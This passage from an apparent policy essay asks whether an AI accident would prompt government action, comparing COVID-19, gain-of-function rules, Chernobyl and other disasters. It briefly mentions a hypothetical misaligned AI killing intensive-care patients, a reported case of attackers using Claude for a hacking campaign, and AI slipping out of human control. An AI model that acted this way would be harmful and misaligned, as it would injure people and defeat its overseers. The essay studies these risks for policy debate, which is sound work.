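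The same could happen after an AI accident. If companies respond by restricting what their systems can access, and no worse accident follows, some people will say the accident was trivial and the restrictions were a waste of money. Others will say the restrictions prevented a disaster. The absence of a worse accident is consistent with both views. People still argue this way about the year 2000 bug, which programmers spent years fixing in advance.

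In an epidemic, researchers can compare places that took different precautions. This is harder with AI, because a developer usually sells much the same system everywhere. But a developer can switch off a safeguard in a test and see what the system does without it, whereas nobody could rerun an epidemic without the lockdown. The developer could publish the results to answer some of the people who say a precaution was never needed, though the test would not settle what the system might do outside it.

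### Where the comparison fails

Case counts measured the spread of one virus, which had a known doubling time for much of March 2020. Tests were scarce and the counts were incomplete, but each case counted was an infection. AI has no comparable number, since nobody can convert time horizons into expected harm. Correcting someone's exponential growth bias about the danger of AI therefore requires first persuading them that something dangerous is growing exponentially.

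The danger from AI is also harder to judge from early incidents than the danger from COVID-19 was. COVID-19 cases multiplied, but each was the same kind of event, and by February doctors already knew that the disease could kill. The public had to imagine more of something it had already seen, and an early death indicated what the disease could do to the next patient. With AI, the worry is that later systems will do things that earlier ones could not do at all, so an early accident with a weak system may reveal little about what a stronger one could do.

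The pace is different too. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. At a doubling time of four months, AI time horizons would take 40 months to grow that much. People would have more time than they had in March 2020 to notice their mistake and act on it, but also more time to get used to each new level of capability.

People also experienced the pandemic directly. Many fell ill or knew someone who had, and even those who did not saw their schools and workplaces close. Most people only read about AI incidents, while many benefit from AI directly. The coronavirus offered no such benefits. People who like a technology tend to judge it less risky, so AI's benefits may reduce concern even about dangers they do nothing to lessen. The benefits are also a legitimate reason to accept some risk, which makes it harder to say how much worry is reasonable.

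### What research on AI messages adds

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply several of these ideas to AI. They want the public to press for policies that reduce AI risk. They argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve this, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

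The evidence that exponential growth bias affects how people judge AI is indirect. Trippenbach and colleagues cite older experiments on other subjects and infer that people will find forecasts of rapid AI progress unrealistic. They did not ask anyone to forecast AI progress, and nobody has yet shown that the public makes the same mistake about AI as it did about the virus. The public probably does, given how often the bias appears in other areas.

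The claim about death fits the COVID-19 evidence less well. In March 2020 the news was full of reports of deaths, and most people became more worried and more willing to take precautions. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that stories about people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots drew intense public interest, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero before those stories appeared in August 2025. People evidently do pay attention to death when it happens to someone they can identify with, so the lack of personal experience seems the better explanation.

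Their main new evidence is a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, so a typical participant saw each message about three times. Participants picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

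The paper's summary says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only which messages people prefer to others, so a message can come last and still persuade people. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, although AI ranks low when people list the most important problems.

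In one respect, these results resemble February 2020, when most Americans had heard of the coronavirus and nearly half were at least somewhat worried about it, but flu was more familiar and worried them more. With AI, the more familiar threat may be harm to jobs and children, though unlike flu, that harm could be serious in its own right and could also get worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about these nearer harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the extreme risks. Whether those rules would do so depends on what people ask for. Limits on how chatbots talk to children would do little to stop an agent from breaking into other companies' computers, whereas independent testing of new models might help with both problems.

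## What governments' handling of COVID-19 suggests about AI

Officials knew more about pandemics in early 2020 than the public did, and many governments had written plans for one. Their performance is therefore evidence about whether institutions act on a danger their own experts have described, which polls cannot measure. AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Nate Soares both found the evidence discouraging. Krakovna looked at how governments handled the outbreak, and Soares looked at what they did afterwards to prevent another.

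### Krakovna's comparison with a slow takeoff

Many people expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer than a fast one because it leaves more time to respond. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so governments would see years of obvious upheaval before the fastest change. Krakovna argued that the extra time would help only if governments could learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious. She thought most governments had failed to do this with COVID-19, despite having the chance.

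Governments had learned some lessons from SARS, but those lessons did not carry over well to COVID-19, which also spread from people who had no symptoms. General AI might similarly differ from weaker systems in ways that make the precautions people developed for those systems ineffective.

Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely. While the virus was spreading in China, Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but most did neither. Because governments had failed to take cheap precautions against a tangible and widely recognised danger, Krakovna saw little reason to expect them to do better with AI, where the danger is harder to picture.

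Agreement also came late. People were still calling the virus overblown in March 2020, and anyone who acted in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking panicky. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions become more competent before general AI arrives, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. Rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, or it might break them without replacing them.

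In a later review of her own post, Krakovna added that Britain had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and that Britain and Canada had imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that limited AI disasters could teach institutions to respond to warnings. Omicron is a limited precedent for AI, because governments had already been fighting the same virus for almost two years, and the next AI accident may look nothing like the last.

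### How far the pandemic resembles a slow takeoff

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that governments could have done better, but he doubted that they would fail with AI in the same way, partly because the pandemic had brought new problems. A country short of masks would normally buy them from a country without an epidemic, but in 2020 there was no such country. By contrast, he expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems grew stronger, so that engineers could study them in weak systems. Other readers replied that governments had also failed at familiar problems. Shah conceded both this and that novelty did not explain the failure.

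He also pointed out that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough for a danger that takes years to develop. This is his best point, since AI time horizons double far more slowly than COVID-19 cases did. But Shah thought a gradual danger might never produce a crisis that forces a decision. Governments closed schools in March 2020 because hospitals were about to fill up, whereas if AI becomes a little more dangerous every few months, they may never face a similar deadline.

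Shah's last reason was that people can try to prevent dangerous AI systems from being deployed, whereas governments cannot stop new diseases from appearing and can only limit the damage. On this view, the fair test is what governments did to prevent pandemics before 2020, given what they knew then. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer.

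Prevention may also be harder with AI because a careful company protects nobody if a careless rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later. New Zealand, by contrast, protected its own people for a long time by being careful while other countries were not. One reader of Krakovna's post thought the problem of careless rivals could make a slow takeoff worse than a fast one, because the developers of the first safe systems would have less of a lead and governments would have to hold other developers back for longer.

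Another reader objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus hardly mattered to most people until early 2020 and then suddenly mattered to everyone. In a slow takeoff, the reader argued, AI would already be doing much of the economy's work before it became dangerous, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 was most relevant to a "medium" takeoff lasting months, while the low level of readiness before 2020, after several smaller epidemics, was most relevant to a slow one. This division is sensible, and it makes the empty stockpiles of 2019 better evidence about a slow takeoff than the confusion of March 2020.

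She was less convinced that seeing AI everywhere would make people fear it. If every home had a robot, some people would take the danger more seriously, but others would say that their own robot was not trying to take over the world. This second group would assume that AI could be no more dangerous than current systems, even without an accident to mislead them.

One can also draw a hopeful lesson from the pandemic, since governments and the public prevented many deaths. A crude extrapolation is that AI will do serious damage but will not cause extinction. Shah mentioned this argument without accepting it. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post written after the emergency had passed, accepts a similar argument. It says that crises usually have middling outcomes, so people should expect partial solutions and political quarrels rather than a ban on AGI or the end of humanity.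 A reader replied that the middling outcome with AI might itself be extinction. Past crises cannot settle the matter, because people can only study crises that humanity survived.

### Soares's argument

In early 2021 Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks. He saw this as practice for AI. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) argues roughly as follows.

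1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning about pandemics, which cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research was an easy way to respond. These are experiments that give a pathogen new properties, in the disputed cases greater transmissibility or virulence. Governments often pay for them, and hardly anyone except a few researchers wants them.
3. Governments did almost nothing.
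4. Restraining AI is much harder, because enormous economic forces favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. An AI warning shot therefore probably would not lead governments to act well either.

Soares had some sympathy with the reply that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis. But he said that anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

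### Whether COVID-19 was a clear warning

The pandemic did enormous harm, but it was ambiguous evidence about gain-of-function research because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Fabian Schimpf pointed out in a comment on Soares's post that officially the virus came from animals, which would give governments no new reason to restrict laboratory experiments. Another reader expected that strong evidence of a laboratory leak would have led to significant action.

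Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, and that the dispute over the virus's origin could not excuse this because vaccines protect people from both natural and engineered viruses. He added that it is a small step from a virus that may have leaked to one that certainly did, and a much larger step from an early AI accident to a misaligned superintelligence. He thought governments that could not take the small step were even less likely to take the larger one.

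Later events have supported Bensinger's point about vaccines. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was cut during negotiations in Congress. One observer thought that supporters of the funding had enough friends in the administration to get it onto the agenda but too little grassroots support to keep it there. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines had been among the first available against COVID-19.

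An AI accident could be just as ambiguous. One of Soares's readers expected people to explain such an accident away by saying, for example, that the company's chief executive was evil and that the accident showed nothing about AI in general.

### Whether gain-of-function research was the easy case

Soares was right that little money was at stake. The US government can also stop paying for research without passing a law, and it had restricted this kind of research before. In 2011 scientists created H5N1 bird flu viruses that some people feared could start a pandemic. The government then set new conditions for funding research on H5N1 and 14 other agents, as Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments. In December 2017, after what Klotz and Koblentz describe as six years of debate,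 the health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund them again.

This history suggests that governments can act without a catastrophe, because the H5N1 viruses had hurt nobody. But their caution did not last, and officials lifted the funding pause about two years before COVID-19 appeared.

Gain-of-function research raises harder scientific questions than financial ones. Officials have to decide in advance which experiments are dangerous and whether the knowledge is worth the risk. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that such research had advanced scientists' knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. One of Soares's readers thought a ban would be a mistake, and gave governments credit for not imposing one in a panic. On that view, the lack of a ban reflects good judgement and is weak evidence of whether governments could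 restrain AI if they wanted to.

It is also unclear how hard anyone had pushed for a ban. Soares wrote that the effort had been valiant, but when readers asked what people had tried, nobody produced a list of campaigns. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* says, tentatively and from memory, that leading biosecurity experts had not focused on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. Soares acknowledged that these experts might name better targets.

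An advocate in Britain described almost the opposite experience. Policy had seemed easy to influence during the pandemic, but disappointingly few people were trying. This is one person's impression of their own field, and it may reflect differences between Britain and the United States. Still, it suggests that what Soares observed was partly the result of how little advocates had done. Another reader criticized the advocates, arguing that if a movement worried about pandemics had not pushed for such an obvious policy, people should expect less of its work on AI too.

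### What governments did later

Soares's claim that governments had done almost nothing to restrict gain-of-function research was nearly true in October 2022. A 2021 Senate bill to make the earlier funding pause permanent had stalled. By late 2026 the claim was no longer true of the United States.

The White House issued tighter rules for risky pathogen studies in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan had spurred the rules, but they were narrower than a proposal from the year before. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the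 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The office missed the deadline. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that there was still no new policy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) still seemed to be funding risky virology. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

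A new US policy (United States Government, 2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek any of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of them, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and making it resistant to treatment. If an experiment only might have such an outcome, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of this research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he says that it rules out experiments like the H5N1 work of 2011 and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

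The policy has large gaps. It does not prohibit privately funded experiments, and the US government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require another law. Members of Congress introduced several bills on the subject in early 2025, and GAO notes that two of them would create an independent board to approve high-risk research. The deadlines for carrying out the new policy run until January 2027.

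Scientists also disagree about what the policy will do in practice. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

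Related rules have followed. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's nearly 50-year-old laboratory safety guidelines to all biohazards. The government has also set new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

International action has been slower. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but they postponed an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The amounts involved partly explain the difficulty. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production of relevant vaccines and drugs in an emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

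Negotiators missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex, in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended that November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains that countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile account of the agreement, reports that the United States says it left the WHO in January 2026.

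### Whether the delayed measures weaken Soares's argument

The American restrictions weaken the argument slightly, because they show that a government can act on an ambiguous warning, even long afterwards. Nobody established where the virus came from between 2022 and 2026, but the people in office changed. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), Wain-Hobson says that little happened in the United States until the 2024 rules, which he considers weak, and credits the real change to the new leadership of the NIH. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said when the president signed the order that such research might cause a pandemic by accident.

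Soares had compared hopes of this kind to the belief that one's own party will become popular, take power and carry out the right policies. This is more or less what happened for critics of gain-of-function research. But the same administration cut vaccine development and left the WHO, so people who wanted broad preparation for the next pandemic got one part of it and lost others. An AI accident might similarly lead a government to adopt one restriction its supporters like while abandoning other precautions.

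The delay is also very long compared with the pace of AI progress. More than six years passed between the WHO's description of COVID-19 as a pandemic and the American policy. In a takeoff that only just counts as slow by Christiano's definition, the economy might double in only four years. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow about twelvefold even in the 441 days between the president's order and the policy. Those 441 days passed even though the president wanted the policy and had the power to impose it without Congress.

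Some advocates would not be surprised by the timing, since campaigners in other fields often expect a significant reform to take six to ten years and many failed attempts. By that standard, Soares gave up early on biosecurity. Such a long timeline is discouraging for AI if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, but much less so if they take decades.

### How much one case can show

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier asked researchers which warning shots were plausible, replied to Soares that governments can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. COVID-19 was therefore only one example, and he still saw perhaps a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about AGI. A hypothetical calculation shows how much one example might matter. Suppose someone gives governments a 30% chance of restraining AI after a clear warning. They also think that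 governments capable of such restraint had a 50% chance of failing to restrict gain-of-function research by 2022, and that other governments had a 90% chance. That failure should lower their estimate from 30% to 19%. If they think the 2026 policy was 1.5 times as likely from capable governments as from others, their estimate should rise to 26%.

Other readers pointed to cases in which governments had done well, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the year 2000 bug and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One reader argued that limiting nuclear weapons was harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since many countries had strong reasons to want the bomb. If so, governments can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one, as Kokotajlo said. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear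 weapons, and they could pressure their allies.

The successes look less relevant to AI when economic incentives are considered. One reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers found good substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Many people want AI, however, and companies expect to profit from each improvement. Yudkowsky similarly argued that making nuclear weapons more powerful does not make their owners richer. These differences support Soares's claim that AI is the harder case, but only a few countries control essential steps in making advanced chips, so a handful of governments might be able to restrain AI without waiting for the rest of the world.

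Governments would also have to want to restrain AI. One of Soares's readers pointed out that Western governments did listen when physicists warned them about nuclear weapons, and responded by building the weapons as fast as they could. A government that learns from an accident how powerful AI has become might do the same. Shah and Evan Hubinger thought the main value of a warning shot would be its effect on AI companies, which might do more safety work without any new law.

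Bensinger replied to the list of successes that Soares considers AGI a harder problem than any that governments have solved, including the year 2000 bug and the aftermath of the 2001 attacks. On this view, governments would have to do better than they ever have, and COVID-19 was a chance to find out whether outside advocates could help them do so. This makes Soares's position more consistent, but it also makes the pandemic less important to it. Even a prompt ban on gain-of-function research in 2021 would have been only slightly encouraging. His pessimism comes mostly from his view of how difficult AI is, so someone who thinks a few modest rules would be enough has much less reason to share it.

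## What makes an accident change policy

Political scientists have studied for decades why some disasters change the law and others do not. They use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. A disaster can make officials pay attention, but what they do next depends heavily on which proposals people had already prepared and who is in power.

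### Problems, proposals and politics

The best-known account of how policy changes comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in US health and transport policy. Kingdon argued that officials notice a problem when a statistic such as a death rate changes or something terrible happens. Meanwhile, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Political conditions change independently of both, as elections bring in new people and the public mood shifts.

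A large policy change becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. Someone still has to persuade officials during that window that a particular proposal would solve the problem. Political scientists call people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

Between policy windows, policy can stay the same for years. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this with the concept of a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who can influence decisions about it. A disaster can break the monopoly by drawing hostile attention from outsiders. But according to *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, which applies Kingdon's ideas to tuberculosis control in South Africa, a focusing event has only a passing effect unless firmer evidence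 of a problem accompanies it. For AI, that evidence might be good statistics on incidents and near misses.

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to include powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as well as disasters. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, prefers a narrower definition, calling an event a *potential* focusing event if it is rare, harms a particular place or community, and comes to the attention of leaders and the public at the same time. Researchers then watch what happens over about two years to find out how much it focused attention. This definition avoids the circularity that Gwern complains of in "warning shot", because anyone can identify a potential focusing event before knowing how people will react.

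Some AI incidents fit this definition badly. It requires leaders and the public to learn of the event at the same time, so that nobody can prepare an account in advance, but an AI developer may know about an incident days or weeks before anyone else. A long series of small incidents also fits badly because it has no single time or place.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. But Birkland now thinks his early work relied too much on the idea that disasters teach people what the real problem is. As time passes, a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it whatever meaning suits its aims. He says an event is not guaranteed to change policy, although it may break a deadlock or speed up a change that had already begun.

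Delay also helps people who oppose new rules, because supporters have to act before public alarm gives way to concern about the cost. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation after an accident may be able to do so by calling for a careful study, without having to win the argument about what the accident showed.

### How often disasters lead to lasting change

People remember the disasters that led to famous laws, so disasters seem to change policy more often than they do. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by studying 85 countries whether or not they had changed anything. It tested whether countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe floods, storms and other hazards in 2007–2011 made more progress on disaster preparedness in the years that followed. The measure of progress was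 governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, on 22 preparedness activities.

About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those that had suffered most from natural hazards did not improve more than the others. The correlations between harm and improvement were very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers measured harm by the number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. In Australia, for example, deaths from natural hazards were nearly three times the long-term average, and in Canada they were less than half of it, but neither country's score changed much.

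The self-reported scores are a serious weakness. A government whose flood defences have just failed may give itself lower scores for problems it had not noticed before, which would hide real progress. The study also cannot show whether a disaster changed policy in another country. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that governments respond in proportion to the harm.

The same disaster can also produce opposite responses. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors, while other countries kept building theirs. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift* points out that the event alone cannot explain such differences.

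Even when new laws follow, they may go in a direction that the people demanding action dislike. The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* describes research on more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 gun laws in the 50 US states between 1990 and 2014. Congress rarely acts after a mass shooting but states often do, and some of their laws loosen restrictions on guns. A legislator who thinks an armed bystander could have stopped the killer will see the shooting as a reason for more people to carry guns.

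None of this research establishes how often AI accidents would lead to policy change. Unlike AI, natural hazards are old problems with established agencies, and few people profit from them. But the research suggests that an accident's severity alone is not enough reason to expect good AI laws.

### Chernobyl, Iraq and Colonial Pipeline

Three cases show how much the response can depend on what people had prepared beforehand.

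| Event | Harm | Cause | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Radioactive fallout over much of Europe, with about 116,000 people evacuated at first | A Soviet reactor | Two international conventions, on early warning and emergency help | 5 months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | About 3,000 deaths | Al-Qaeda, then based in Afghanistan | The invasion of Iraq, among other things | 18 months |
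| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States | Criminals using ransomware | Compulsory security rules for pipelines, then a law on reporting cyberattacks | 3 weeks for the first rules, 10 months for the law |

#### Chernobyl

The Soviet government at first said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation, and Moscow admitted to an accident only after Sweden pressed it. The delay made it clear that no treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours.

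A solution was already available. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of which the Soviet Union was already a member, had published voluntary guidelines on sharing information and on emergency help, and it had staff who could draft a treaty. Political conditions were also favourable, because the Soviet leadership was becoming more open and the fallout had crossed many borders.

Governments agreed on the two conventions quickly, partly because the conventions required little of them. They dealt with what countries should do after an accident, and countries did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. After an AI accident, governments might similarly agree quickly to report incidents to each other but still let developers build much the same systems.

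#### Iraq

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States went to war in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's leaders were, and in March 2003 it also invaded Iraq. The commission that investigated the attacks found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together on operations against the United States. Inspectors did not find the stockpiles of banned weapons that the US government had given as its main reason for the war.

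A 1998 law had made it US policy to support removing Saddam Hussein's government, three years before the September 11 attacks. In Kingdon's terms, people who wanted a war with Iraq already had their solution, and the attacks gave them a problem to attach it to. The same could happen after an AI accident. A government that already wanted to ban a foreign company's chatbot, or to monitor what its own citizens ask chatbots, might present that as the solution even if it had nothing to do with the cause of the accident.

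#### Colonial Pipeline

The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline in 2021 reached its billing systems but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself and paid a $4.4 million ransom. The shutdown led to queues at petrol stations, which apparently made the attack more memorable than earlier, more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. One of those attacks cut off power to about 230,000 people, but the outages lasted only hours and made little impression outside the security world.

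After the Colonial Pipeline attack, officials could act fastest where they needed no new law. The Transportation Security Administration already had legal power over pipeline security but had relied on voluntary guidelines. It issued its first compulsory pipeline rules three weeks after the attack. Congress took ten months to pass a law requiring companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks, and the agency responsible for the detailed rules missed its October 2025 deadline to finish them.

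If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 2.4-fold in the five months it took to agree on the nuclear conventions, and nearly sixfold in the ten months before the US reporting law.

#### Institutions that already exist

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from other crises. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks failed in all the major economies at once, people understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the power to respond. The Financial Stability Board, which grew out of an earlier body, still monitors the financial system almost twenty years later.

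The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few new international rules followed, because no institution had the authority to make them. AI is in a similar position, and much of the evidence about an AI accident would also belong to private companies, whereas any country can measure the radiation from a nuclear accident for itself.

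Wilkinson and colleagues chose their cases to show different kinds of response, so the cases cannot show how often crises lead to policy change. COVID-19 also gives reason not to expect too much of existing institutions, since the World Health Organization was in place from the beginning and countries still mostly acted independently.

### Eight conditions for an AI warning shot

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from 2026, lists eight criteria that an AI accident would have to meet to produce an effective response. The post applies the first seven to several kinds of accident, including a pandemic that someone causes with an AI system's help.

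| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Plausible, since safeguards against misuse are imperfect and users can remove them from models they download |
| Timely | People still have time to prevent something worse | Uncertain, because the pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | People feel the harm and notice it | Yes |
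| Sudden | The harm arrives quickly enough to feel like a single moment | Yes, if the disease spreads within weeks |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible | Yes for most people, though experts have warned of it |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI was a cause | Doubtful |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response available | A workable policy already has well-placed supporters | Ready for biosecurity, less so for AI |

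The pandemic best meets the criteria about the size of the shock, because it would kill people everywhere and nobody could ignore it. But investigators might never establish AI's role, and people who doubted that role would not see the pandemic as a reason to limit AI.

The post does not apply the last criterion to its cases because meeting that criterion depends more on advocates than on the accident. If the accident were a pandemic, governments would already have many biosecurity proposals to choose from, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and larger stocks of protective equipment. These could save many lives, but they would do little about the post's main concern, an AI system that people cannot control.

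The eight criteria are more useful for finding the weak points of a hoped-for warning shot than for calculating its chance of success. An accident with an independent 70% chance of meeting each criterion would have only about a 6% chance of meeting all eight, and at 90% each, the chance would be 43%. But the criteria are not independent, because a sudden accident is also more likely to be visceral and unexpected. Not all of them are strictly necessary, either. Security experts had expected something like the Colonial Pipeline attack for years, and it still led to new rules. Three Mile Island did almost no harm, yet it affected nuclear power for decades.

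The post also sets a demanding standard for success. It is written from the view that the development of more capable general AI should halt immediately, so it focuses on accidents that would turn people against the technology. Someone who would be satisfied with compulsory testing or better security could count many more accidents as successful.

### How a disaster can increase demand for AI

A disaster may make people want more AI. In a pandemic, researchers would use AI to search for drugs and design vaccines, and governments might use it to spot suspicious orders for genetic material. AI companies could then say, perhaps correctly, that AI was saving lives. People would easily see that AI had helped with the cure, but they might still disagree about whether it had helped cause the pandemic.

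Cyberattacks create the same incentive. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign, it justified continuing to release such models by saying that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. If a hostile government were behind the next attack, people might be angrier with that government than with the company whose model it used.

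A successful AI weapon could produce even less backlash. If one army's drones easily defeated another's because an AI system had written better software for them, most governments would probably want the software. Similarly, the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 alarmed Americans, and within a year Congress had voted large sums for science education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. That was a sensible response to falling behind in a race, but a similar response to an AI weapon would not help people who want to slow AI development.

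Defenders may need good AI if attackers already have it. But they may not need the most capable general systems if narrower tools, such as a program that only screens DNA orders, would work nearly as well. A government that decided before a disaster which kind it needed could strengthen its defences without also speeding up the development of more dangerous systems.

### Whether to wait for a disaster

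Many researchers expect that governments will accept strict and costly limits on AI only after harmful incidents or near misses, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). They disagree about what to do in the meantime, and others think governments could act without a disaster.

#### Hoping for a disaster

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore argues that it is wrong to hope for a disaster, because AI safety exists to prevent disasters, and that a disaster probably wouldn't change policy as hoped anyway. She imagines a misaligned AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have lost interest or settled on another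 explanation.

Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Her own example is ChatGPT. She had thought hard about whether machines could master language, so when she saw one do it, she changed her view of AI at once, left her job and founded the campaign group PauseAI US.

Her moral objection applies only to people who want a disaster, not to those who expect one. One reader suggested hoping for windows of opportunity, which need not involve deaths. The reader also thought that people who expect such windows should act differently from those who expect slow persuasion, perhaps by saving some proposals for the right moment and avoiding premature alarms that would damage their credibility.

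ChatGPT's release is also weaker evidence for her theory than it seems. It led several governments to set up AI safety institutes and hold an international summit, although presumably few of the officials involved had prepared for it as she had. The governments did not agree on binding limits, so preparation may affect the quality of a response more than whether there is one.

#### Acting before a disaster

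A more hopeful view is that governments can act before a disaster if leaders understand that their own lives are at risk. On this view, most comparisons with past disasters are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a train crash before making new rules because other people would suffer, but an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including the politicians. The main example of governments recognizing a danger early is nuclear weapons, whose power they understood before anyone had exploded one.

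The example partly undercuts the argument, because those governments raced to build the weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but serious negotiations came after Hiroshima, and they failed. So nuclear weapons show that leaders can take a danger seriously in advance, but not that they will respond with restraint.

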